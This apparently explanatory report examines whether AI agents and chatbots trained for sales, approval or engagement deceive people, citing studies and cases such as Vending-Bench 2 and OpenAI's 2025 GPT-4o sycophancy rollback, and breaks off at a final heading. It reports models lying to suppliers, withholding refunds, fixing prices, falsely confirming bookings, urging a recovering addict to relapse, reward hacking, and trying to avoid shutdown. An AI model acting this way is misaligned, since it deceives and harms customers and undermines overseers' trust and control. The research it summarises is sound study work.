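Some companies want an AI agent to run the whole business. Andon Labs, which tests such agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model operates a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints, and is scored on how much money it has at the end.

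In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Some of its methods would get a human manager sued. It falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. It told a customer that her refund was on its way, then decided not to send it. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. That goes well beyond what a sensible owner would say, but it still isn't an instruction to commit fraud.

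Later models haven't entirely stopped. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cites Vending-Bench 2 as evidence that Claude Opus 5 can also use misaligned tactics on suppliers to get a better price. The paper's own experiments train models to persuade, but a model can behave this way without being trained on sales.

### AI agents that shop

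An agent that shops for someone could protect her from much of this. It doesn't get tired, it can compare fifty sellers in a minute, and a countdown clock shouldn't rush it into buying, but it also has weaknesses.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had language models choose products in a mock online shop while randomly changing each item's position, price, rating and labels. The models' choices depended on an item's position on the page, and different models favoured different positions. They tended to avoid items marked as sponsored and to prefer those with a platform's endorsement. Small changes to a product description could also noticeably increase a seller's share of purchases.

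Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buying agents often accepted the first decent offer, so sellers gained far more from replying quickly than from offering a better product. If millions of people use the same shopping agent, a seller who finds such a weakness can exploit it with all of them.

Platforms and sellers may be able to exploit shopping agents' biases without deliberately looking for them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that did this. Consumers lost out, although the platforms and sellers had made no agreement. A platform gains when the agent picks a product the platform promotes, a seller gains when the agent pays more, and each can discover by trial and error what helps the other.

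### What a simulated shop can show

A simulation can show that a model will cheat a supplier under some instructions. It can also help explain why, since researchers can replay the same negotiation with one sentence changed, as Fish and colleagues did with the plans. And because a simulation records every email, researchers can find lies that might go undiscovered in a real shop.

Vending-Bench is much worse at showing how often this would happen. Its customers and suppliers are simulated, so they don't sue, warn each other or recognise a false claim from last year. A model may also detect that the shop isn't real and treat it as a game in which bluffing a supplier is acceptable. That would make real misconduct rarer than the simulation suggests. But misconduct could also be more common, because real sellers might push an agent harder than a benchmark does, or reward it for behaviour they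 don't examine closely.

A real shop can turn out very differently from a simulated one. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it lost money. It didn't cheat its customers or form a cartel. Newer models are better at business, so a shop run by one of them might do those things, but a simulated balance of $8,000 doesn't establish that it would.

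## Do language models trained to please or sell behave worse on other tasks?

A company can train a chatbot on ratings and purchases, much as it trains a feed on clicks. The chatbot might then learn to mislead customers, and several experiments show how this happens. This behaviour might also carry over to other settings, so that a model trained to sell televisions becomes less honest about medicines. Such carryover would make a shop's chatbot a risk even to people who never shop there, but there is much less evidence for it.

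### Training for a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the new version.

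In one task, the user wanted to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or a show. The booking tool always failed and returned an error message that only the chatbot could see. When the chatbot mentioned the error, users tended to rate it lower. After training, it often said that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

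In another task, simulated users asked for help with problems such as smoking, gambling or theft. In one version, 2% of them gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those 2% and to advise everyone else sensibly. In a version with 10% susceptible users, it told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days that he needed "a small hit" to get through the week. When the researchers changed only the description of his character, from dependent on the chatbot to open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him against relapsing.

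The cue can be arbitrary. When users' profiles differed only in their favourite colour, the chatbot learned to encourage those who liked red. When the opening messages didn't indicate who was susceptible, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

A tester who poses as an ordinary user might therefore notice nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is misleading or against their interests. The scores often didn't change even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When 2% of the users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's.

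The researchers tried to fix the problem by adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, although it improved the test scores. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a failure.

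The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify users who reward harm, even when they are rare. It doesn't show how many real users would reward harm, because the researchers set that proportion themselves. Real users' approval can also mislead, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude. Companies do train on ratings, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 because the model flattered people.

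A customer given a false booking confirmation would find out when she arrived at the airport. By then her thumbs-up would already be in the training data, and to correct it the company would have to connect her complaint to a conversation she had rated weeks earlier.

### Selling, campaigning and posting

Training for sales seems to do less damage than training for other kinds of competition, at least in the one experiment that compares them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Llama and Qwen, wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had said about both versions. The researchers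 told the models to stay truthful.

Another model then checked messages about products, candidates and stories not used in training. The table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
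| | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |

El and Zou give relative increases in their abstract, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. The 14% increase in deceptive marketing is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, and the 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs the 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, although the two figures come from different training methods.

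The test used one pitch for each of 1,024 products, so Llama's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches, which chance could easily produce. Qwen's rise in disinformation is about 32 extra posts, roughly four times the typical error due to chance. On a platform with a million such posts, the same increase would mean about 31,000 more false ones. But Llama's disinformation fell by about 23 posts under the same training, so competition for readers doesn't always make a model less accurate.

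Some of the errors are minor. In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. In a post about a bombing, it reported 80 deaths when the article gave a toll of at least 78. The first error might matter to a buyer with a silicone allergy, but neither looks like deliberate deception.

The gain in persuasiveness extended to people. In a separate check, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They said only which description would make them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show whether false claims were the reason.

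### When the customer finds out later

A shopping chatbot does much worse when customers rate it before they know whether the product suits them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop in which the chatbot could see a table of each product's features but the customer could not. If a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot scores as well for falsely telling her that a television has 8K as for truthfully telling her so, and better than for disappointing her by saying it doesn't.

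As training on these immediate ratings went on, simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the value of what they bought fell. The researchers scored value as −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. They also trained a chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning how their purchases turned out. In a study with 200 people, the two chatbots compared as follows.

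| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing. A company that looked only at the first row would see no problem, because people liked both chatbots about equally at the time.

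In a real shop, customers can return a television that turns out to be wrong for them, and returns cost the retailer money. A retailer that trained its model on returns as well as ratings would have some protection against rewarding bad recommendations. This works less well for a vitamin that does nothing, because the customer may never find out.

### Does the habit spread to other tasks?

Williams and colleagues found some early signs that training a language model to please users can make it behave worse on other tasks. They trained one chatbot to advise people who were considering something risky, such as taking up smoking. When they gave it a booking task it had not been trained on, it falsely claimed that bookings had succeeded. Bad behaviour carried over unevenly, tending to appear where the new task rewarded similar behaviour.

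Wei and colleagues measured more directly whether worse behavior spreads to other tasks. They first trained small models to act as prosecutors in games based on 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A second model played a juror and gave a probability for conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. Each game had a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could count any factual claim the list didn't support as fabricated.

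When facing a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutors initially made about one fabricated claim per game, but after 100 training steps they made more than six. The researchers then tested the same models on two tasks they had not trained on. In one, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist tried to persuade a patient to change her diet. Fabrication rose substantially in both, and more than doubled for the larger of the two main models.

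This is good evidence that a model's habit of inventing persuasive claims can carry over to a new subject, although the nutrition test had only 28 games. But all three tasks involve persuading a reluctant listener, so a model that has learned to invent whatever convinces a juror can do the same with a house buyer. Evidence of a wider change would be the same model inventing symptoms when summarising a patient's notes for a doctor, a task that involves no persuasion. The experiment also starts with criminal trials and ends with selling, whereas the question here is whether learning to sell makes a model behave worse on other tasks.

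Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. The models accepted more of these claims after persuasion training than before it, so they were not simply lying. But teaching a model to spot fabrications almost perfectly hardly reduced its use of misleading tactics.

Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to win over the juror, though the reward didn't distinguish them from making things up. Adding a penalty for misleading tactics cut their use by more than half, but models trained with it ended up much less persuasive than those trained without it. A shop that wants an honest sales model might therefore have to give up some sales.

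Liang and colleagues come closest to testing whether training a model for shopping affects its other work. They trained a model only on marketplace conversations, then gave it general tests of truthfulness, sycophancy and privacy. After training on immediate ratings, its average score for avoiding made-up information fell from 0.44 to 0.43, its sycophancy rate rose from 68.5% to 70.0%, and its refusal rate for requests for private information fell from 62% to 58%. These changes are small, and chance may explain some of them.

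The model trained on later ratings improved on all three tests. Its score for avoiding made-up information rose to 0.50, its sycophancy rate fell to 66.7%, and it refused 71% of the privacy requests. On these tests, the good effects of training in a shop carried over more than the bad ones did.

### From a friendly chatbot to a medical question

Companies also train chatbots to be warm, because people want a pleasant companion. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested how this affects factual answers. They had the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. Then they fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

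The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and by an average of 7.4 points across four sets of questions. The average rise was larger when the user sounded sad (11.9 points) or offered a wrong answer first (11 points). The training conversations had not rewarded wrong answers. The abstracts of the preprint and of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, both report increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the preprint's average of 7.4.

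In a convincing control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many mistakes as the originals or fewer, so the damage came from the warmth, not from fine-tuning itself. General tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not detect the damage, just as the sycophancy tests had not detected the targeted manipulation.

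A person who asks a companion chatbot about her medication would care about an 8.6-point rise in errors. But the training rewarded a style, not sales or time in the app, and answering exam questions is very different from treating patients. Researchers also disagree about how much damage the training does. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful answers. Cheung and Yang, who wrote it, trace part of the problem to how the training conversations are built, and pair warm replies with disagreeable users to reduce it. If that works widely, a company could have a friendly chatbot with fewer side effects.

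Training a model on approval from users who tend to like unethical replies might make it less honest in general. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, simulated therapy conversations in which some users were "biased" in this way. They trained a small Llama model on the conversations that users rated best, then tested it for deception under pressure. The test counts cases in which the model's answer contradicts what it had concluded was true, for example by endorsing an advertisement that it had just identified as misleading.

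| Share of biased users | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate | 27.9% | 30.5% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the model becomes more deceptive even when only 10% of users are biased. Their figures support this only weakly, since the rate of deception is lower at 20% than at 10%. The increase when half or more of the users are biased is more convincing, but a real service is unlikely to have that many.

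### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can carry over to unrelated tasks, not just from one sales task to another. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples.

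Mia Taylor and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way work will be graded instead of doing it well. The tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, were ones where cheating does almost no damage, whereas insecure code is harmful in itself. After the training, the model also fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

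A chatbot that flatters a customer for a better rating is also reward hacking, so Taylor's result gives some reason to worry about consumer training even where each flattering reply is harmless. But Taylor's study used only examples in which the model cheated, while a shop's data would include a few misleading conversations among many honest ones.

The training data may not need to contain cheating. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on conversations in which a model expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also produce emergent misalignment. Musical taste is a very low-stakes subject, though a company training a music assistant would more likely teach it popular taste.

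Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Forecasting* that inspecting a dataset often fails to show whether training on it will cause broad misalignment, and that developers now find out by testing the finished model. They had an AI read training data and forecast the failures. Its forecasts were promising but not yet reliable enough to decide which examples to keep.

### How far it reaches

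Emergent misalignment appears only in some situations, and Li and colleagues could predict which ones. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and similar texts tend to produce similar lists. Before the harmful training, they compared the model's lists for the training examples with its lists for 822 test questions. The further a question was from the training examples, the less harmful the answer tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly.

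Misalignment depends on the format of the training examples as well as their content. When Li and colleagues changed the format but kept the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

Training a model to sell televisions could still affect how it gives medical advice, because subject is only part of what makes two tasks similar. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) finds that bad behaviour spreads more evenly across subjects than across kinds of task. When tutoring in other subjects, a model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject misbehaved more than a model trained to give bad critiques.

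A shopping assistant and a medical chatbot both advise people on what to do. If these findings hold for sales training, bad behavior learned from selling should carry over more easily to the medical chatbot than to a system that sorts X-rays, even though both are used in medicine.

Training can also change a model's behavior on other tasks only when something in the conversation resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was told that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

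They repeated this with insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in the standard test, but 22.3% were misaligned when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples. Models trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations had the same hidden problem.

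This is a limit on emergent misalignment, but it isn't very reassuring. If a company adds a few thousand pushy sales conversations to a large set of good ones, the resulting model might pass tests of its medical advice and then recommend an expensive treatment as soon as a patient mentions her budget. Nobody has shown this for sales data, but a test that doesn't include prices couldn't rule it out.

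The measured rate of bad answers also depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the well-known 20% rate for models trained on insecure code came from a small selection of questions. On 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That would still be far too high for a hospital, but it is a better guide to how a model behaves on questions that weren't selected for producing bad answers.

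### The missing experiment

A search found no studies that train a model on shopping or entertainment and then test it on high-stakes work. Liang and colleagues trained on shopping but tested only general honesty and privacy. Ibrahim and colleagues tested medical knowledge after training for warmth. Neither study had the model do a job, such as deciding which patients a nurse should call first.

Most of the training experiments also used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the best models of late 2026. Most also relied on simulated users who rate exactly as the researchers instruct. Larger models might resist bad incentives better because companies give them more safety training, but they might also be better at working out which customers they can mislead. The models that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench were among the strongest of their time, but the benchmark doesn't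 show whether any particular training caused the lying.

One finding counts against relying on a strong model to take more care when the stakes are real. Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. In a replay of that test, the UK AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that telling the model its target was a real person did not lower its rate of attack. Nothing links that behaviour to consumer training.

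The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could train two copies of a strong model on the same shop conversations, rewarding one for sales and the other for how well the product suited the customer. Both copies would then handle the same insurance claims, some written in the ordinary way and some written as a shopper would talk. If the sales-trained copy misled more claimants, the reward would be the likely cause, because it would be the only difference between the two copies' training. If that copy misled only the claimants who talked like shoppers, an ordinary test of claims handling would miss the problem.

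## Have methods from consumer products been carried into higher-stakes work?

Training a model on one task can give it habits that carry over to another. People also carry methods between companies, as when engineers change jobs or managers copy what worked elsewhere. This is easier to trace than carryover inside a model because people leave articles, interviews and court records.

It is also easy to overstate how much has been borrowed from consumer products. A hospital that ranks patients by a score somewhat resembles a feed that ranks videos, but its managers may not have taken the idea from feeds. So I count a method as borrowed only if the people involved described it that way or the record shows where it came from.

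### A thumbs-up as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users. More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

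Suppose a man asks whether he should quit his job to open a café that serves soggy cereal. An honest answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer earns 0.6 from the main reward and has a 0.9 chance of a thumbs-up. (The numbers are invented.) If w is the weight on the thumbs-up, the totals are:

- Honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w
- Flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

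Training favours the honest answer as long as w is below one third. Above that, it favours flattery, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest answer and nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. But the test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly repeated the measure used in training and favored a model that had learned to earn approval.

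Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good metrics. It launched the model on the basis of the metrics and later called this the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

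OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and try some updates on volunteers first. The first promise seems the most useful because it lets testers' doubts outweigh good metrics.

OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people find out later whether the advice was good, as the simulated television buyers did, but it should help less if months of flattery have changed what satisfies them.

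"Borrowing" may not be the right word for this episode, because OpenAI didn't take a consumer method into counselling. ChatGPT was already a consumer product, improved with ordinary tools such as rating buttons and A/B tests, when users brought their personal problems to it. OpenAI writes that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less often a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

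### Counting who comes back

Some of the methods came from other consumer companies, along with the people who knew how to use them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI hired thousands of people as it grew, many from technology giants that try to keep users looking at a screen.

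Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley told the reporters that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI chose that month had stood out on this measure in the A/B test, according to four employees.

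OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review, though the employees' account makes the launch look less like an oversight.

OpenAI's rollback removed the most obvious flattery in four days, but a milder form lasted for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. It was better than older versions at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. It stayed the default until GPT-5, a less flattering model, replaced it in August.

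The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A list of cases can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania has the same limit, since some people with those conditions will use any product this popular. But in the spring of 2025 the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no good way to notice if its product was making people ill.

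GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, according to a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI argues in its defence that people return to a useful product, and that it wants "healthy engagement". That is partly fair, but people also return to a friend who always agrees with them. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day when OpenAI finally retired it in February 2026, and that some of them protested.

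### A chatbot trained on staying

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, optimized for engagement much more directly.

The researchers labeled millions of past chatbot replies by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept chatting, and in another, if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. They then trained a small model to predict these labels. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

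A thirty-day A/B test compared three versions with a chatbot that had no such scoring.

| A good reply is one after which the user... | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that kept people chatting differed somewhat from those that brought them back the following month, so the choice of proxy matters even when the goal is engagement. The researchers treated longer conversations and more return visits as the goal and didn't measure whether anyone was better off.

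In this case, a consumer product borrowed the method. Irvine and colleagues modelled their work at Chai on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to make language models more helpful, honest and harmless by training them on people's ratings. Chai kept the training method but replaced the ratings with signs of user engagement.

In March 2023, the same month as Chai's paper, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai's app. His widow blamed the chatbot. The reports don't connect his death to this way of choosing replies, but they show that the stakes can be very high for some users of an entertainment chat app.

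### One assistant for blenders and blood tests

A shop's ranking model can only rank products, so its errors are confined to shopping. A general-purpose assistant can recommend a blender and explain a blood test in the same conversation. Unless the company separates these uses, both answers come from a model with the same training, including whatever it learned from millions of thumbs-up ratings.

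When OpenAI launched a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week asked the chatbot about health and wellness. Doctors need a licence to give consultations, but most of these people were using an app that they might also use to choose a gift.

A company can train its model separately for medical questions, or test those answers more strictly. OpenAI tested answers about suicide and health before the GPT-4o update. But it had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could have missed that the model would agree with a patient's wrong guess about her symptoms.

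### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives companies another reason to care what people do inside a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) that ads would not influence answers, that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would not show ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

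OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer, labelled as sponsored.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown very quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In September OpenAI opened it to Amazon's advertisers, as Hale (2026) reports in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*. By October it had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

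Much of chatbot advertising is borrowed from social media, and the borrowing is documented. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for each click or let the system bid for outcomes such as purchases. They can also target custom audiences and install a pixel, a piece of code that reports what visitors do on their website. Social media companies have used all of these tools for years. The tools are now used alongside a chatbot to which people describe their plans, budgets and worries in full sentences.

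Chatbots don't have to carry ads. *LLM Ads Explained*, a guide for marketers, reports that Google and Microsoft also place ads in their AI products, but that the AI search company Perplexity stopped running them.

Critics so far have mostly questioned whether OpenAI's promises will hold, rather than pointing to answers that an advertiser has changed. A University of Sydney critique (2026) calls the promises vague and easy to reinterpret. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* questions whether a language model can tell which conversations are sensitive. If a woman asks for low-salt recipes because her husband's kidneys are failing, the conversation is about both cooking and illness, and a grocery ad might seem harmless or might promote food that is bad for him.

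The promise covers only time spent, so a company could keep it while trying to increase the number of people who open the app each day, which was the goal in Turley's memo. More conversations also give the company more places to show ads.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which the company started testing in September. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business pays for. Even if ads never affect ChatGPT's ordinary answers, the user may be discussing a purchase with a language model that works for the seller, inside an app that she trusts for advice. The experiment with the simulated television shop suggests what such agents might learn if businesses train them on sales or on ratings given straight after the chat.

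Outsiders could check the central promise without access to the model. They could ask ChatGPT for product recommendations every week and see whether companies come up more often after they start advertising, compared with similar companies that don't advertise. An increase wouldn't be conclusive, because a company that starts advertising may also be getting more popular for other reasons.

### What the states allege

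Eight American states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 argue that ChatGPT's engagement and its bad advice are connected. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company called its products safe when they weren't. The complaints describe dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failures to discourage violence and suicide. They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

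OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, as well as parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI released a version for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has said that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

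Florida sued in June, Texas in October and California in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

These are still allegations. The public record supports the weaker claim that OpenAI trained a model partly on approval, chose it partly because people came back to it, and released it despite some testers' doubts. It doesn't show that anyone set out to make users dependent. OpenAI probably has the evidence that could settle this. In June, a coalition of 42 states demanded its records on advertising, user engagement, health data and sycophancy, as Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

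Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, according to PPC Land. That is a reasonable use of a public statement, but it may lead other companies to explain less when something goes wrong.

### Police who studied Wal-Mart

The most explicit call to copy consumer companies came from the police. In 2009 Charlie Beck, who was about to become chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, and the analyst Colleen McCue published an article in *The Police Chief* magazine on what police could learn from Wal-Mart and Amazon about fighting crime in a recession. One of their examples was Wal-Mart's discovery that people buy more bottled water, duct tape and strawberry Pop-Tarts before a big storm. The store can stock up in advance, and police could similarly send patrols to a place before a crime happens.

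The idea of predictive policing came from retail, but PredPol, the best-known software for it, adapted a method from earthquake science. Burglaries, like earthquakes, make similar events nearby more likely for a while. The Los Angeles police helped to develop PredPol and used it for most of the 2010s.

An important weakness of the comparison with Wal-Mart is that police can't correct their forecasts the way a shop can. A shop that overestimates demand for Pop-Tarts can see its mistake in the unsold stock. If police patrol a street where a burglary was forecast and none happens, they can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol scared off the burglar.

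Crime data also depend partly on where officers are, which can create a feedback loop. In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues used the same kind of urn model as in the two-song example to show that software that learns from crimes found by patrols can keep sending officers back to one neighbourhood regardless of true crime rates. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug arrests in Oakland. The method would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

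But both results come from models or simulations, and PredPol's makers said they didn't use drug arrests. They relied on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which are mostly reported by victims, so any feedback loop should be weaker. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, run by PredPol's developers, found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols that used the software and those that used an analyst's map. The developers also reported that the software reduced crime by about 7%, but the police department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the department's data were too poor to show whether it worked.

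Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing its budget, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing two months later. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Any method would rarely be right about one small area on one shift, so this doesn't prove that the software was worse than guessing, but the predictions would have been of little use to an officer. The company shut down at the end of that year, and after about a decade nobody could tell whether its method helped.

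### Job applicants with star ratings

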